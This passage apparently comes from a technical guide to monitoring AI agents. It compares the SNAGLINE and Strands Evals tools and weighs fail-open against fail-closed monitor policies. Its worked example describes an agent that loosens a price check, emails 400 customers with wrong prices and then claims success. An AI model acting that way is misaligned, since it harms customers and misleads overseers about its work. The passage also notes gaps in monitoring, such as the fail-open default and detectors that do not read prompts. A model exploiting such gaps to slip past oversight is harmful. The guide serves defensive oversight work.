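Suppose the shop's harness can't pause a run, so the agent carries on after the first alert at step 6:

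| After step | Added to the report | New alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The agent has loosened the price check | No |
| 8 | Wrong prices are live, and the next action is to email 400 customers | Yes, grade 4 |
| 9 | The emails have gone out | Yes, the shop now has to correct them |
| 10 | The agent displayed both prices and ignored the difference | No |
| 11 | An upload timed out, with no known link to the prices | No |
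| 12 | The agent claims success | No, but the report stays open |

This makes three alerts. Sending one alert per visible error would also produce three, at steps 5, 6 and 11, but none would be about the emails.

The time-out belongs in a separate list of unlinked errors. A failed run can contain a second, independent fault, and operators could miss it if the report put every error into one chain.

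The report also shouldn't close as soon as the alarm score drops. In the price-file run, the CUSUM score falls below its threshold at step 7 and rises above it again at step 11, so the alarm would clear just after the agent loosened the price check and return when the file server timed out. IChemE's definition of a flood avoids this by using a lower threshold for the end than for the start. A cascade report could do the same, and also stay open until somebody has confirmed the repair.

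### SNAGLINE and Strands Evals

Two documented tools each cover part of this work. *SNAGLINE* has three response modes:

1. **Observe**, the default, only sends alerts to places such as a log, Slack or an on-call system.
2. **Callback** runs a function that the operator has written. It might set a flag that the harness checks before the next step.
3. **Halt webhook** sends any alert with a score of at least 0.8 to a web address and waits up to 250 milliseconds for the answer "continue" or "pause".

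The third mode stores the answer but doesn't stop anything by itself. The harness has to check the answer and define what a pause does.

The tool compares the alarm score with the 0.8 threshold, although the threshold setting has "severity" in its name. In the documentation's example, three identical searches score 0.5, so they wouldn't trigger a halt request. An optional detector gives a score of 0.9 to repeated actions with outside effects, such as a duplicate payment, which is a crude way to account for harm.

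Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes an evaluation package called Strands Evals. Its failure detector uses a language model to read a recorded session and assign each failure to one of more than 20 categories. Operators can hide failures that the model reports with confidence below 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The documentation calls this filtering "by severity", but a model can be very confident that a trivial failure occurred.

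| | SNAGLINE | Strands Evals |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | After each step | On a recorded session |
| Method | Mostly fixed rules | A language model |
| What it reports | Trigger, score, short description, step and time | Location, category, confidence and evidence |
| Can it request a pause? | Yes | No |
| Does it look for a root cause? | No | Yes, in a separate analysis |

Neither SNAGLINE nor Strands Evals produces the whole cascade report. SNAGLINE's detectors don't read prompts or responses, so they can't find the supplier's note. Strands Evals might find it, but usually too late to prevent harm. An operator could use SNAGLINE to pause a run and Strands Evals to help diagnose it during the pause. The harness would still have to supply the list of changes and the next action.

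### If the monitor fails

If a monitor crashes, loses its connection or returns something unreadable, the harness has to continue or stop without it. By default, SNAGLINE lets the agent continue if the web address it contacts doesn't answer in time or sends an invalid reply. Its developers argue that a monitoring tool must never crash the agent it watches. The default also prevents a faulty monitor from stopping every agent in a company at once.

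The drawback is that the monitor may fail just when the operator needs it. A network problem that makes an agent's tool calls fail could also cut off the address that would have sent the pause order.

The problem is less obvious in Strands Evals. If the model's output for part of a long session is malformed, the detector returns an empty result for that part, which could look the same as finding no failures. Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead gives a separate verdict of "unknown" when evidence is missing, and they tested having the harness also block actions with that verdict.

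With part of the monitor's information missing, this policy let an agent carry out unsafe actions in 8 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 52 without the monitor. But the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.7%. If 10 of 1,000 runs were malicious, the policy would, at these rates, prevent about four harmful runs and lose about 99 legitimate tasks. It would be worthwhile if one harmful run did more harm than losing about 27 legitimate tasks, which is likely for a deleted customer database but not for a misplaced draft.

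If the monitor fails, the harness doesn't have to treat every action the same way. It can let the agent keep reading and working on its own files, but hold anything that changes a shared system. In customer-service runs like those Cuadron and colleagues studied, most work could continue, because few steps change anything outside the agent. Stopping can also do harm, for example halfway through moving a database, so the operator should decide in advance which operations the agent may finish.

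Operators also need to know when the monitor itself fails, since a stopped monitor and a healthy run both produce no alerts. SNAGLINE can update the timestamp of a "heartbeat" file as it works, and a separate program can alert the operator if the updates stop. The heartbeat shows that the monitor is running, but not that its detectors work, because by default SNAGLINE logs a detector's crash and keeps running. Operators can test the detectors by regularly sending a harmless staged error and checking that the alert arrives.
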